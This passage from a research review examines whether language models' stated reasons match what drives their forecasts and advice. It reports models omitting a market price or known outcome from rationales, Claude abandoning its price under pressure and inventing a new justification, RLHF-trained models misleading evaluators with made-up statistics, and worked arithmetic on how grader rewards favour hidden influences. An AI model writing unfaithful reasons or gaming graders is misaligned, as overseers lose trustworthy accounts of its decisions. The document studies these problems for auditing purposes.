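The studies of prices measure the first two things but not the third. Tao and colleagues require a short rationale with each forecast and a list of the search results the model relied on, but they don't report whether the rationales in trading mode mention the price. Alur and colleagues compare scores, and Kim and colleagues extract a single number from the model's output. Murphy's agent has to explain each change in its running probability, which is promising, but the record has no separate place for the price the agent started from.

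Any expectation about whether a model will disclose its use of a market price is therefore an inference from other tasks, such as the puzzle study in which DeepSeek-R1 rarely acknowledged helpful hints. A prompt that tells a model to start from the price probably makes a mention more likely, since the model can describe following the instruction. A price that appears among forty search results comes with no such instruction. Anyone who has already run the same questions with and without the price could test this with little extra work, by taking the forecasts that moved furthest and counting how many rationales mention the market.

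### Forecasts from other agents

Some systems run several agents on the same question and give their conclusions and arguments to a supervising model, which these can influence much as a market price does. Alur and colleagues compared three ways of combining the forecasts of ten agents on ForecastBench. A plain average scored 0.1140, a supervisor that read all ten and produced its own forecast scored 0.1168, and a supervisor that had to choose the best of the ten scored 0.1191.

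The researchers inspected the traces and found that supervisors gave too much weight to outliers. One agent out of ten could move the final forecast by more than its share if it made an unusual argument. This is at least partly because supervisors read the agents' reasons, whereas an average ignores how persuasive each agent is. It could also make the final rationale harder to interpret, because a supervisor that adopts the outlier's argument may present it as a finding about the world and omit that the other nine agents, with similar access to the news, disagreed.

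In the version that worked, the supervisor instead looked for disagreements between the agents, ran new searches to settle them, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the change. This version scored 0.1125. In preliminary tests, Murphy tried an approach based on this one, passing on the agents' traces without their probabilities. It did worse than a simple average on his ForecastBench questions.

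An auditor can apply the earlier methods here by deleting one agent's report and rerunning the supervisor. If removing the outlier's report moves the final forecast by twelve points and removing any other report moves it by one, the rationale should show that the forecast depends far more on the outlier. The published comparisons don't include this test.

### The model's own earlier forecast

A model that returns to the same question every few days may also rely on its previous answer. ForecastGym is well suited to studying this because every version of the model receives the same stored search results. In the main condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash also receives its last forecast and rationale and short notes it has kept. The instructions are to weigh the earlier forecast as one input and not to anchor on it if the evidence has changed.

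With all of this, Gemini's forecast moved by an average of 4.5 points from one date to the next. Without the notes, but with the earlier forecast and rationale, it moved by 4.9 points. With no memory, it moved by 8.4 points, more than the market did, and moved in the same direction as the market only half the time.

Some of that steadiness is justified. Each date's search results are largely new, so the earlier forecast carries information from articles the model can no longer see. Tao and colleagues also ran a version that reread all the earlier articles but didn't see its earlier forecasts, and its forecasts moved by 5.9 points. Most of the steadiness therefore seems to come from having the older evidence in some form, and the remaining point or so may come from seeing the earlier forecast and its rationale. Accuracy hardly differed between these versions.

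Four models forecast whether Norway's central bank would raise interest rates in September. They kept emphasizing softer inflation in their notes, and their forecasts drifted down from one date to the next while the market's rose. The bank raised rates. Any one of those rationales might have seemed reasonable given that day's news.

The answer format also prevents the models from listing the earlier forecast as a source, because they list the search results they relied on by number and the earlier forecast has no number. Between 92% and 95% of the results they cite first appeared at the latest date, so a reader could easily conclude that the new articles produced the forecast when it had barely changed since the previous date. Tao and colleagues don't test how often this happens, but removing the earlier forecast from individual prompts would show it.

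### When the outcome leaks

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so researchers often test models on past questions and try to restrict them to what was known at the time. They usually do this by asking a search service for pages published before a certain date. Tao and colleagues checked how well this works by repeating two of the original searches for each of 60 questions after the outcomes were known. They used a language model with access to the outcomes to judge whether the search results revealed them.

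| Search results | Outcome all but stated, no date filter | Outcome all but stated, with date filter | Brier score from filtered results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% of questions | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper (Google results) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | no suitable filter | – |
| Tavily, stored before the event | 10% | – | 0.224 |

Exa's filter had no effect because it removes only pages with a known later date, and 61% of its results had no date. Most of the 10% for stored results is not leakage. It includes errors by the judging model and facts that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the threshold.

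Gemini's score of 0.080 on Exa's filtered results is far better than the market's 0.176 on the full set of questions. Anyone who saw only that score would think Gemini was an exceptional forecaster. But its rationales might have discussed form and injuries when the prompt already contained the match result. In that case, removing the articles about injuries wouldn't have changed the forecast. Tao and colleagues didn't check the rationales for this.

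Publication dates are a poor guide to what a page contains, partly because pages change after publication. A match preview may later become a match report at the same address, with the original date. Paleka and colleagues found a page with a claimed publication date of 14 January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize of the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, which was announced that October. Search ranking can also leak information, even when every page really is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 ranked the city's Institute of Virology prominently, though few people outside the field would have looked for it at the time. No single article in such a list contains the leaked information, so neither a filter nor a trace that cites its sources accurately would reveal the ranking's influence.

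Other researchers report much lower rates of leakage. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained later information, and Murphy's audit found it in 1.5% of the results his agent saw. The rates differ partly because the studies count different results. Murphy's search engine applied a date filter, and the audit found later information in 341 (15%) of the 2,272 results it returned, close to ForecastGym's range of 17% to 27% for filtered results. A second filter, which used a language model to read each result, removed 320 of the 341, so the agent saw 21.

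Those 21 results were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%. So a low rate of leakage per result can still affect many questions, and one leaked result may be enough to decide a forecast. To check whether leakage mattered to their scores, Alur and colleagues replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flagged results. The Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This suggests that leaks didn't inflate their overall result by much, but it doesn't show what moved the forecast on any particular question.

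Knowing that a question has been settled can be enough to reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester in 2025 uses this as a settled question, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. A model that inferred the answer this way but justified it by life expectancy at 95 would be right, but its stated reasoning would be unfaithful. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had resolved early in this way, so a model could answer them without forecasting.

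A related weakness is that questions written from news reports can give away their answers. One asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that these flaws inflated the published results of forecasting systems, only that the systems could have exploited them.

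### Can a model ignore an answer it knows?

Search filters don't help if the outcome is in the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, but a model may know about later events. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. But if it did know, its first answer seemed sincere while denying something it could state under a slightly different prompt.

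Some testers, such as ForecastGym's, tell models not to use any knowledge of later events, including the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Murphy, studied how models handle forecasting questions from before their knowledge cutoff and concluded, as their title puts it, that *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Tao and colleagues don't depend on the instruction. They rank a model only on questions that opened after its release, so it can't have learned the outcomes in training. As a check, they also ran GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released after the questions had resolved. Without search results, it scored 0.266, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, so it showed no sign of knowing the answers.

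Murphy audited reasoning traces for leaked knowledge, meaning events, dates or outcomes that the model couldn't have known on the forecast date. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a check on disclosure. The audit can prove a leak, for example when a trace mentions next month's election result, but as Murphy acknowledges, it can't rule one out, because the knowledge may move the probability without appearing in the text.

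Telling a model to ignore an outcome it has seen may make its trace even less informative. The model can appear to comply by never mentioning the result, even though the result still affects its probability. Acknowledging that influence would show that the model had broken the instruction.

The reliance formula is little help when the model learned the outcome in training, because an auditor can't remove the outcome from the model's parameters and run it again to obtain *s*, as they could with a price in the prompt. The closest substitute is a model released before the event. But if the newer model gives 90% where the older one gave 40%, the difference could come from knowing the answer or from being a better forecaster.

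## Do these findings carry over to strategic and policy advice?

Governments and companies also ask language models what to do. In an example from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a military command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it to suggest deterrent options. Advice like this contains forecasts, so a factor that can shift a forecast without appearing in the model's stated reasons can probably shift its advice too. How often this happens is unknown, because the most closely related experiments mostly measure how recommendations change and don't count how many explanations acknowledge the cause.

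### What a recommendation adds to a forecast

Suppose the ceasefire talks have collapsed, and a neighbouring government asks a model whether to impose sanctions on the side that walked out. The government wants talks to restart within six months and wants to protect its exporters. The model has to decide which options to compare, estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each, and weigh the two goals against each other.

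| Option | Chance that talks restart | Lost exports |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 20% | none |
| Asset freeze | 30% | €0.2 billion |
| Trade embargo | 40% | €1.5 billion |

Let *v* be the exports, in billions of euros, that the government would give up to raise the chance of talks by one percentage point. Each option's score is *v* × (chance in points) − (lost exports). At *v* = 0.10 the scores are 2.0, 2.8 and 2.5, so the model should recommend the asset freeze. At *v* = 0.15 they are 3.0, 4.3 and 4.5, so it should recommend the embargo.

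A remark in the prompt that the minister is tired of half-measures could raise the weight *v* from 0.10 to 0.15. Few memos state such a weight, so the reader would learn only that the embargo is best "on balance". The same remark could instead raise the embargo's estimated chance of success from 40% to 44%, which at *v* = 0.10 lifts its score to 2.9 and puts it first. That four-point shift reverses the advice, yet it falls below the five-point threshold that Sarfati and colleagues use to count something as an influence. The remark could also lead the model to leave out an option, such as an offer to mediate, and the memo would then contain no statement about that option for the reader to question.

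Comparing only the final recommendations can miss a large influence. The freeze scores highest for any *v* between 0.02 and 0.13, so a remark could raise *v*, the value placed on talks, fourfold from 0.03 to 0.12 without changing the recommendation.

Outcomes are even weaker evidence about a recommendation than about a forecast, and they cannot show that *v* was right. If the government freezes assets and talks restart, that is slight evidence about the 30% figure and none about the other two, because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected options.

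### Advice that changes when the user names a price

In the closest experiment on advice, *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef told Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to act as senior pricing strategists and recommend a launch price for a T-shirt. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin of at least 50–60%, and the prices of competing premium shirts ($40–95) and luxury shirts ($100–180). Like most policy questions, this one has a range of defensible answers. Over 1,000 runs without any suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT recommended $56.97.

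The researchers then added one sentence saying someone had suggested a particular price. They varied the price and its source, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey, and collected more than 350,000 recommendations in all. When the suggestion was $52, Claude's average recommendation fell by $2.66 if it came from an intern and by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey.

The formula for a model's reliance on a market price also applies here. Averaged over all the sources, Claude's price fell by $5.38 when the suggestion was $52 and rose by $6.41 when it was $78. A straight line through those two results gives the suggestion a weight of about 0.45. For GPT, a suggestion of $47 lowered the price by $4.51 and one of $70 raised it by $11.42, which gives a weight of about 0.69 plus a rise of about $2.40 regardless of the suggested price. When an intern suggested $58, almost exactly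 GPT's usual price, its average rose by $6.07 to about $63, above the suggestion. Anchoring can't explain that, so the added sentence must also have affected the recommendation in some other way.

Much of this influence may be reasonable. An adviser should take McKinsey more seriously than an intern, and Claude gave suggestions less weight as they became less plausible, almost completely ignoring the suggestion of $1,000. As with a market price, the reader mainly needs to know that the suggestion influenced the advice.

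The second part of the experiment is harder to defend. After the model gave its own price, the user asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and suggested a different price, naming its source. If the model didn't adopt that price, the user repeated the suggestion up to four more times. The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, suggestion given at the start | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT, suggestion given at the start | GPT, after one challenge | GPT, after up to five |
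|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52 / $47 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 / $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A suggested price carries the same information whether it comes before or after the model's first answer. The challenge also shows that the user has doubts, which might justify a small revision. It doesn't justify Claude adopting $78 in 94.8% of conversations when an intern suggested it, nearly as often as when McKinsey did (99.8%). Cohen and Hage-Youssef sometimes attribute the effect to simply asking "Are you sure?", but the question always came with a price, so the experiment can't show the effect of the question alone.

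In an exchange described as representative, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium shirt. When the user said that an intern had suggested $160, Claude switched to $160. Its new justification began "Reconsidering the product specifications" and moved the shirt into the luxury category, although the brief had placed it among premium basics. The justification didn't mention the intern, so a colleague who received only the final recommendation would think the $160 came from a closer look at the specifications.

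By the definition used for forecasts, that justification is unfaithful. But Cohen and Hage-Youssef's main results cover prices and don't show how many justifications acknowledge the suggestion. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash and dropped it after finding its answers unreliable and little affected by suggestions. The effect may therefore be less general than the results for the other two models imply.

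### Does the reason for rejecting an option matter?

A policy memo usually gives reasons for rejecting the alternatives, often that they lack something. Someone can test such a reason by supplying what was missing and asking the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on quiz questions in which each possible answer came with a short profile.

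In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one film and said it had ruled out the other, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying the director had died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, it kept its first answer.

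The overall result is less clear than that example. Across about 380 questions put to three small models, 25 answers switched to the rejected option only with the relevant sentence and 7 only with the irrelevant one. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to 18 questions, under 5% of the total. With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, which could easily be chance. With six options per question instead of four, the counts were 32 and 15, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

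The clearest result came from the six-option version, where a sentence irrelevant to the model's stated reasons changed the answer more often when Rastogi attached it to the option the model had named as rejected than when he attached the same sentence to one it hadn't mentioned (36 cases against 9). The named option is often the model's second choice, and almost any change to a close second may be enough to change the decision. The relevant sentences also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and among the pairs closest in fluency the main effect was weaker and no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

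Another of his findings needs no such caution. About 32% of the specific reasons for rejection were false claims that a profile lacked some fact. A reader can detect these errors by checking the profile, without running an experiment.

The same method would suit the sanctions memo, but a stated reason can affect the model's estimates without changing its recommendation. Suppose the model says it rejects the embargo because allies won't join it, and the auditor adds a report that they will. If the model then raises the embargo's chance of success from 40% to 42%, the embargo's score at *v* = 0.10 rises to 2.7, which is still below the freeze's score, so the recommendation stays the same. An auditor should therefore ask for the estimates as well as the recommendation.

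### Wargames and foreign-policy decisions

Researchers have also put models in charge of simulated governments. Three recent studies recorded both the models' choices and their stated reasons, but none directly tested whether those reasons were faithful.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action, and then privately chose an action and wrote a rationale for it. The announcements matched the actions about 70% of the time. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced on 84% of turns, but at middle levels it escalated further than announced on 70% of turns. These mismatches are bluffs aimed at an opponent. They don't show that the private rationale misstated why the model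 acted, since a model can honestly explain its own bluff.

Payne asks whether the rationales drive the decisions, and his evidence is mixed. Claude wrote that it would stop short of all-out nuclear war, and it always did. But training could have produced both the statement and the restraint, without the statement causing the restraint. In the four games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing, yet it kept choosing restraint and won none of them. Payne counts this as a sign that its reasoning was disconnected from its decisions. That may be too harsh, because its rationales also listed avoiding nuclear use as an objective, and a leader who gave that objective very high weight could accept defeat without contradiction.

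His design would allow a much better test, because the simulation passes each written assessment word for word to the decision stage. A tester could replace the assessment with one from a different turn and see whether the action changes. The tester would need to use the action the model chose, not the one the game recorded, because the simulation sometimes escalated actions at random to represent accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned this into all-out nuclear war. Comparing the rationale with that outcome would wrongly suggest that the model had misdescribed its choice.

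A model's explanations can also seem more peaceful than its actions because of how researchers label the explanations. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave the same crisis exercises to six models and to groups of MBA students. The models picked actions from a menu and explained their choices. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, while the most common theme in the explanations, at 34–38%, was "strategic stability and de-escalation".

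This may only look like unfaithful reasoning, because the label also covers deterrence and signals to adversaries, which are ordinary reasons for a severe action. The students also escalated. Solopova and colleagues compare themes and severity across all decisions together, so their figures can't show that any particular action contradicted its explanation. Their prompt also had each model write its chosen action before its explanation. Unless a model had reasoned out of sight first, the written explanation can't have produced the choice, although it may still describe the causes correctly.

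Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, changed one input at a time, which is closer to what an audit requires. They wrote 151 scenarios, put different countries in the decision-maker's role, and asked eight models for a recommendation and a short rationale, about 380,000 times in all. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when advising North Korea.

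Jensen and colleagues point out that advice may properly depend on which country receives it. The comparison shows that the country influenced the choice, but an auditor would still have to read the rationales to see whether the country appears there as a reason. The advice also varied between runs of the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a single pair of memos that disagree is very weak evidence that the country affected the advice.

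### The case for and against transfer

People often draft policy memos with general-purpose models from the same families that left cues in exam questions out of their stated reasoning. These models probably also leave out some influences when the subject is a policy question such as sanctions. But the measured rates don't carry over, because they differed widely even between studies of exam questions, and the 23% rate for unreported news articles comes from a small model trained specifically to forecast.

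Shared training is another reason to expect these findings to carry over. Cohen and Hage-Youssef cite earlier work in which models trained on human feedback matched their answers to what the user seemed to believe and gave up correct answers when challenged. Claude's behaviour in the pricing experiment fits this pattern. GPT-5.4 Mini was much more resistant, so the general method of training doesn't determine how strong the tendency is.

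Developers can train a forecaster on resolved questions, whereas training on advice has to rely largely on somebody's opinion of the text. This weaker feedback is not a strong reason to expect advice to be less faithful than forecasts. Training on outcomes rewards accurate answers rather than honest reasons, and in Anthropic's experiments it raised acknowledgement rates only modestly.

The main reason to doubt that these findings carry over is that advice may depend more heavily on written steps. Comparing several options on several goals could be like METR's harder clues or Boppana and colleagues' difficult science questions, where the models seemed to need the writing. Payne's models wrote about 1,200 words per decision, but length alone doesn't show that the decision depended on the words. In a more suggestive study, cited by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike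 far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. The written reasoning may well have affected those recommendations, but so did the choice of language, and a memo would rarely list that among its reasons.

Even if a model has to write out its steps to reach a recommendation, a hint about what the minister wants can influence that recommendation without any written steps. The hint can change *v*, or add four points to one estimate, and every later calculation can still be correct and fully reported. A long memo is therefore likely to be a better guide to how the model got from its estimates and weights to a recommendation than to where those estimates and weights came from. This is an inference from the forecasting and exam studies, and none of the work described above tested it on policy memos.

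### One memo, two ministries

An auditor could test this by requesting the same sanctions memo on behalf of two ministries. In this invented example, the Defence Ministry wants an embargo and the Trade Ministry opposes all sanctions. Both prompts contain the same articles and ask what the government as a whole should do. Both also describe the two ministries' positions, because Defence's support might be evidence that the state would enforce an embargo properly. The prompts differ only in the line naming the ministry that requested the memo.

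The auditor asks for the options considered, the estimates for each option, the value placed on each goal, a recommendation and the reasons for it. The meaning of a difference between the two sets of memos then depends on which of these items differs.

| Difference between the memos | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The Trade memo explains the effect on exporters in more detail, with the same estimates and advice | Legitimate tailoring |
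| The Trade memo recommends the freeze and says that it gives priority to exporters, as the ministry asked | Legitimate tailoring, if the ministry did ask for this |
| The estimates and stated priorities match, but the recommendations differ | Unreported influence on the weights |
| The embargo's chance of success is 42% for Defence and 38% for Trade, with the same evidence cited | Unreported influence on the estimates |
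| The Trade memo leaves out the embargo without saying why | Unreported influence on the options |

The second row doesn't apply to the test as described, because both prompts ask about the government's interests. It would apply if the Trade Ministry had asked for advice on its own remit, and different weights would then be appropriate. The memo should still state them, since a cabinet that receives both memos might otherwise take them for two independent judgements of the same question. No such request could justify the fourth row, because the chance that an embargo restarts talks doesn't depend on who asked for the memo. A memo that openly lowered the figure to suit the Trade Ministry would still be bad advice, even though it would be faithful.

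These differences have to hold on average over many runs. If the model recommends the embargo in 62 of 100 memos for Defence and 38 of 100 for Trade, the gap of 24 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten memos each, a split of six against four would be almost no evidence of a difference. Differences in the estimates take fewer runs to detect. If the estimates have a standard deviation of six points across memos, a four-point gap between two averages of 100 memos is nearly five standard errors.

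The gap implies that about 24 of the 62 embargo recommendations for Defence depended on who was asking. The auditor can then count how many of the 62 memos give the ministry's position as a reason. If only five do, at least 19 of the 24 leave it out, though the auditor can't tell which ones.

A gap could also arise because the word "Defence" steers the model toward security and the word "Trade" toward exports, regardless of what either ministry wants. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor can repeat the test with the positions exchanged, so that Trade favours the embargo and Defence opposes it. If the model now recommends the embargo mostly to Trade, it is following the requester's preference. If it still recommends the embargo mostly to Defence, it is responding to the ministry's subject, which is also an unreported influence unless the memo mentions it.

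## What happens when graders reward the reasoning they read?

An audit like the one with the two ministries takes hundreds of runs, so most people who judge a forecast or a memo just read it. Developers also use such judgements in training, where people or other models score a model's outputs and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. If the score covers the rationale, the model learns to write rationales that graders like, and a grader may well like one that leaves out the main cause of the forecast.

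### What a grader can and cannot see

A grader who reads the ceasefire rationale can judge whether it is clear and considers both sides, whether the articles say what the model claims, and whether 52% is a sensible reading of mixed evidence. These checks would catch errors like the false claims about profiles in Rastogi's quiz experiment.

The grader can't tell whether the market price influenced the forecast, because the model could have written the same paragraph either way and earned the same score. Even with the whole prompt, the grader can tell only that the price was available, not whether the model used it.

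Even a close fit between the reasons and the number doesn't show that the reasons produced the number. A model that copies a number and then writes reasons to suit it should score very well on fit, perhaps better than a model that reasoned its way to an awkward conclusion.

### A reward with two terms

Suppose a developer trains a forecaster with the reward

*R* = −(*p* − *y*)² + *kG*,

where *p* is the stated probability, *y* is the outcome (1 or 0), *G* is the grader's score for the rationale, from 0 to 1, and *k* sets how much that score counts. The first term is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better. If the true chance is *q*, the expected reward is

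−*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)² + *kG*.

Without the last term, the forecaster does best by stating *p* = *q*. The first two terms don't depend on the rationale, so they reward an honest probability whatever rationale the model writes.

The last term then determines what the model writes. Suppose the grader is a model instructed to reward independent analysis. It gives 0.7 to a ceasefire rationale about the talks and the shelling, and 0.5 to one that also says the forecast started from the market's 60%. At *k* = 0.1, leaving out the price adds 0.02 to the reward for every forecast without lowering accuracy. That is about three times the expected accuracy penalty for stating 52% when the true chance is 60%. Making *k* smaller weakens the incentive and slows the learning, but doesn't remove the incentive, because for any *k* above zero the best rationale is still the one with the highest *G*.

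Developers could ask graders to prefer disclosure, which would reverse this. But the graders would be rewarding a sentence about the market, which a model can write whether or not it used the market price.

The grader's score can also distort the stated probability. If the true chance is 0.60, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Stating 0.80 worsens it by 0.04, to 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. Exaggerating still increases the total reward if it raises *kG* by more than 0.04. At *k* = 0.2, the grader only has to score the rationale for 80% more than 0.2 higher than the rationale for 60%, which could happen if confident forecasts come with cleaner arguments.

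Smaller exaggerations need much less encouragement, because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error. If *G* rises by *g* for each unit of *p*, the forecast that earns the most reward is *q* + *kg*/2. With *k* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, that is 0.65 instead of 0.60, which worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. A grader who rewards caution would instead pull forecasts towards 50%.

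During training, luck can make an overconfident forecast look better than an accurate one. If the true chance is 0.60, a forecast of 0.80 scores better than 0.60 whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The penalty for overconfidence becomes clear only in the average over many questions. The grader scores the reasoning for every forecast immediately, and its scores probably vary less.

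There is still a reasonable case for grading a model's reasoning. Outcomes take months to arrive and are weak evidence about the quality of any one forecast, while a grader can point out today that a forecaster misread an article. If the model's reasoning does produce its forecast, correcting the reasoning should improve the forecast. The value of grading reasoning depends on how far graders' approval differs from what they would want to approve if they could see everything.

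### Approval can rise while accuracy stays the same

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence on this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then training the language model to score highly with it. Wen and colleagues applied it to a small model that answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its answer. They also trained a programming model, rewarding it when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

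People then judged outputs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The models' accuracy barely changed, but approval rose in all three experiments. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
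|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In one case it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

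The experiment had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined its code and found that the reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. Its rewards could therefore track correctness only through how the argument sounded. The language model received only the beginning of each story during training, and GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of these extracts insufficient to settle the question. In the paper's reruns, the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

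Chandna and colleagues then repeated the one experiment of the three that used general chatbot ratings. With a newer model, full stories for both models and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would still have approved more of the wrong answers. When they withheld the missing text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't explain all of the original pattern, although they say in their summary that it does.

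In a reply printed with another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the design by arguing that training software commonly shortens long inputs and that real people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. The critics' argument is stronger for ordinary chatbot training. A developer who wants correct answers about a story would give the reward model the story, and the original paper didn't mention that its reward model lacked access to it. The programming result is better supported. About a third of those prompts were also cut short, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

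The flawed version may be more relevant to forecasting. Someone who grades a ceasefire forecast in October can't look up whether the governments signed in December, so the grader is in much the same position as a reward model without the story. This is an inference from a different task, but it suggests that scoring rationales before events resolve is riskier than scoring them afterwards. Even afterwards, the grader learns only whether the event happened, not what influenced the forecast.

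### Persuasive text and human-like explanations

Language models are now very good at changing people's minds, which is relevant to how easily they could impress a grader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, and had prepared for about eight hours.

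Much of the AI's advantage came from saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. Its lead disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers held it to human speed and length against debaters who had since received extra coaching. A grader may be similarly impressed by a rationale that includes many facts about the talks, the prisoner exchange and the shelling, regardless of which ones mattered.

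These experiments measured changes in participants' opinions. The researchers told the AI which side to argue, so the experiments didn't test whether its arguments were its reasons for a decision. The participants also weren't grading the text. The study shows that the AI can persuade people, but not that training on graders' scores would lead it to use that ability in forecasts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, did compare persuasion with truth. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of their claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%, and where these methods increased persuasion, they also lowered factual accuracy. A grader who checks facts could avoid rewarding the less accurate answers, but wouldn't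 catch a rationale that omits the market price if every statement in it is true.

Asking a model for a more sensible-looking explanation can also make the explanation less faithful, even without further training. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. In the film-review task, a model labels a review positive or negative, then edits it as little as possible so that it would give the opposite label. The researchers then show the model the edited version as a new review. If the label flips, the edit counts as faithful, because the model identified a change that would alter its own decision.

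People had already marked the passages they thought justified each label. The researchers calculated what share of the model's edits fell inside those passages. If a model makes five edits and four are in marked passages, it scores 0.8.

In one version of the prompt, the model had to name the main reasons for its label and then edit those parts of the text. This made the edits smaller and closer to the human markings, but they flipped the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that these explanations reflect the structure of the prompt more than what drives the decision. In their abstract, they make the more cautious claim that this prompt didn't consistently improve faithfulness, so the drop in faithfulness probably varied across models and tasks.

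Larger models gave explanations that were both more human-like and more faithful, and each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. The flip rate is a limited measure, since a model could flip its label by inserting a new insult into a review without revealing why it liked the original. Still, someone who compared the prompts only by how well the explanations matched human reasons would have picked the less faithful one. A forecasting prompt that requires a base rate, three drivers and a counterargument could have the same effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

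### How benchmarks grade a forecaster's reasoning

Two recent benchmarks score forecasters' reasoning as well as their forecasts. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical series such as electricity demand, taxi trips and share prices. Gemini 3 Pro compares a model's reasoning with a reference text and scores it from 1 to 5 on four qualities: relevance to the domain, correctness of the forecast, relevance of the events it cites, and consistency between the logic and the numbers.

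Another set of AI agents wrote the reference texts. One agent drafted the reasoning, another turned it into numbers, and a third checked that the two matched. Ahamed and colleagues kept a reference only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for consistency and its forecast beat a simple rule that repeats the last cycle. The agents could look up events from the forecast period, such as earnings reports, but not the numbers they had to predict.

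Models with higher reasoning scores tended to make smaller errors. Part of this correlation is built in, because correctness is one of the four qualities and the references had to lead to accurate forecasts. As Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge, more capable models also tend to be better at both reasoning and forecasting.

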